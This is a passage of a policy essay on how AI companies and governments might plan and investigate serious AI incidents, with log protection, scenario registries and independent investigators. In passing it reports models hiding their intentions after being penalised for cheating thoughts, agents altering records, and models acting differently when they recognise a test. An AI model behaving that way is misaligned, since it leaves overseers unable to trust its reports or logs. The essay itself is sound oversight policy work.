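Models also change faster than plans do, so a protocol that assumed readable chains of thought could become useless within a year. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating led it to hide its intentions. Putting the technical details in an annex and updating it with each major model, as the PARTNERS trial did for each virus, would address this. A review every three years, like the privacy review of Scotland's hibernated study, would be much too slow.

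AI companies might sign such a plan, since some have already accepted outside scrutiny. Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's embedded team, and OpenAI let outsiders read about 1,300 transcripts. Narrow redactions and secure rooms can protect trade secrets, so secrecy is not a reason to refuse altogether. A harder problem is that a company may most want to keep its freedom in the worst incidents. Mengesha notes that vague commitments preserve bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and proposes changing the incentives. Governments could offer companies with good plans lighter regulation or public contracts, and companies could post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. Without such incentives, the companies most willing to sign will probably be the ones that least need a plan.

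The records may be false as well as incomplete. Patients don't edit their own charts, but some of OpenAI's agents altered records, and in October METR warned that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour. It wants companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as they protect critical security systems. That means copying logs immediately to a place the agents can't reach and checking them against another organisation's logs. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis, which counted about 17,600 automated actions, gave outsiders a source that OpenAI did not control. Reruns also help, because investigators can see what a model does without relying on its own account, although a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

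Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face attack. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. They are right that voluntary agreements can't replace this power, because a company can end them. California's legislature has advanced a bill on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. These organisations would check companies' safety measures, which is a different job from investigating a failure.

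A government body would still need most of the plan. A subpoena can't recover deleted logs, and even with legal powers, officials would lose time if they hadn't agreed beforehand on which questions to ask. Arnold and Llerena want the new body to work with outside experts such as METR.

Mengesha proposes a way to start before such a body exists. A public authority would keep a registry of emergency scenarios, and each company would file what it would do in each one, what would make it act and what resources it had set aside. A first version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing companies, a reviewer and regular exercises. Mengesha admits that companies might file impressive plans they can't or won't carry out, which might make everyone feel safer than they should. Unannounced rehearsals would expose some of those plans, if companies had agreed to be tested this way when they filed.
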